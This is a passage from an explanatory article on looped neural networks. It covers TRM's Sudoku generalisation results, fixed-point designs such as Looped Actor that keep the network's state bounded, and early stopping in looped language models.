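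Tran and colleagues tested this more directly with Sudoku. They trained TRM on grids with 20% of the squares hidden (about 16 of 81) and tested it on grids with up to 50% hidden.

| Layers of computation | 30% hidden | 40% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 95.5% | 78.1% | 32.3% |
| 56 | 95.5% | 78.2% | 32.4% |
| 70 | 95.5% | 78.3% | 32.5% |
| 84 | 95.5% | 78.3% | 32.6% |

Doubling TRM's computation solved almost no additional puzzles, though it didn't lower accuracy either. DART, which changes the training signal, helped more, raising accuracy on the hardest grids to 38.5% at the greatest depth.

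When few squares are hidden, a solver can usually fill them in one at a time by elimination. When more are hidden, it may have to try a number, follow the consequences and undo the choice if it fails. Training only on the easier grids would have done little to teach a network this. Tran and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of explicit mechanisms for checking answers, exploring alternatives and backtracking. But the DRC learned a limited form of backtracking without such a mechanism, so the training puzzles may explain the failures as much as the design does.

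### Fixed-point models and looped language models

Several designs from 2026 try to make long runs safe by having the network settle on an answer. Rusch and colleagues based Looped Actor on one of them, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, which repeats a transformer block f until its state satisfies

z\* = f(z\*; x)

Another design, Equilibrium Reasoners, also uses the state in which the network settles as its output.

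The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model limits how much of the old state carries over in each loop. Looped Actor's block has two transformer layers, each with two parts, and every part multiplies the state by a learned number, α₁, before adding its own contribution. At the end of the loop, the block multiplies the state by a second number, α₂, and adds the input x with a weight of 1 − α₂α₁⁴. If both numbers were 0.9, each loop would directly keep about 59% of the old state and add the input with a weight of about 41%. If the parts' contributions are also bounded, the state stays bounded however many loops the network runs.

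Keeping the network's state bounded removes one possible cause of overthinking, but the state can still alternate between values, or settle on a wrong answer as PI-Net did on some large mazes. Stability makes it safe to run the network for longer, but the network must also have learned an update that makes progress on longer problems.

The same applies to looped language models. Rusch and colleagues describe looping as a new way to give such models more computation at test time, citing 2025 work by Geiping and colleagues and by Saunshi and colleagues. Geiping and colleagues' model can stop when its probabilities for the next token hardly change from one loop to the next, much as Looped Actor stops when its action probabilities settle. This rule saves computation on easy tokens, but it can't detect when the model has settled on a wrong prediction.

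Testing whether loops extend a language model's lookahead would require tasks with a controlled number of steps, such as the path-star graphs from the section on layers. One could train a looped model on graphs with short arms, test it on longer arms with additional loops, and compare it with a model of the same depth whose layers don't share weights. Both models would have to choose the first step without writing out any reasoning. If the looped model's accuracy on longer arms rose with the number of loops, it would have learned a way of tracing paths that works on longer arms than those it was trained on. If its answers merely stopped changing, the result would be like TRM's on the harder Sudoku grids.
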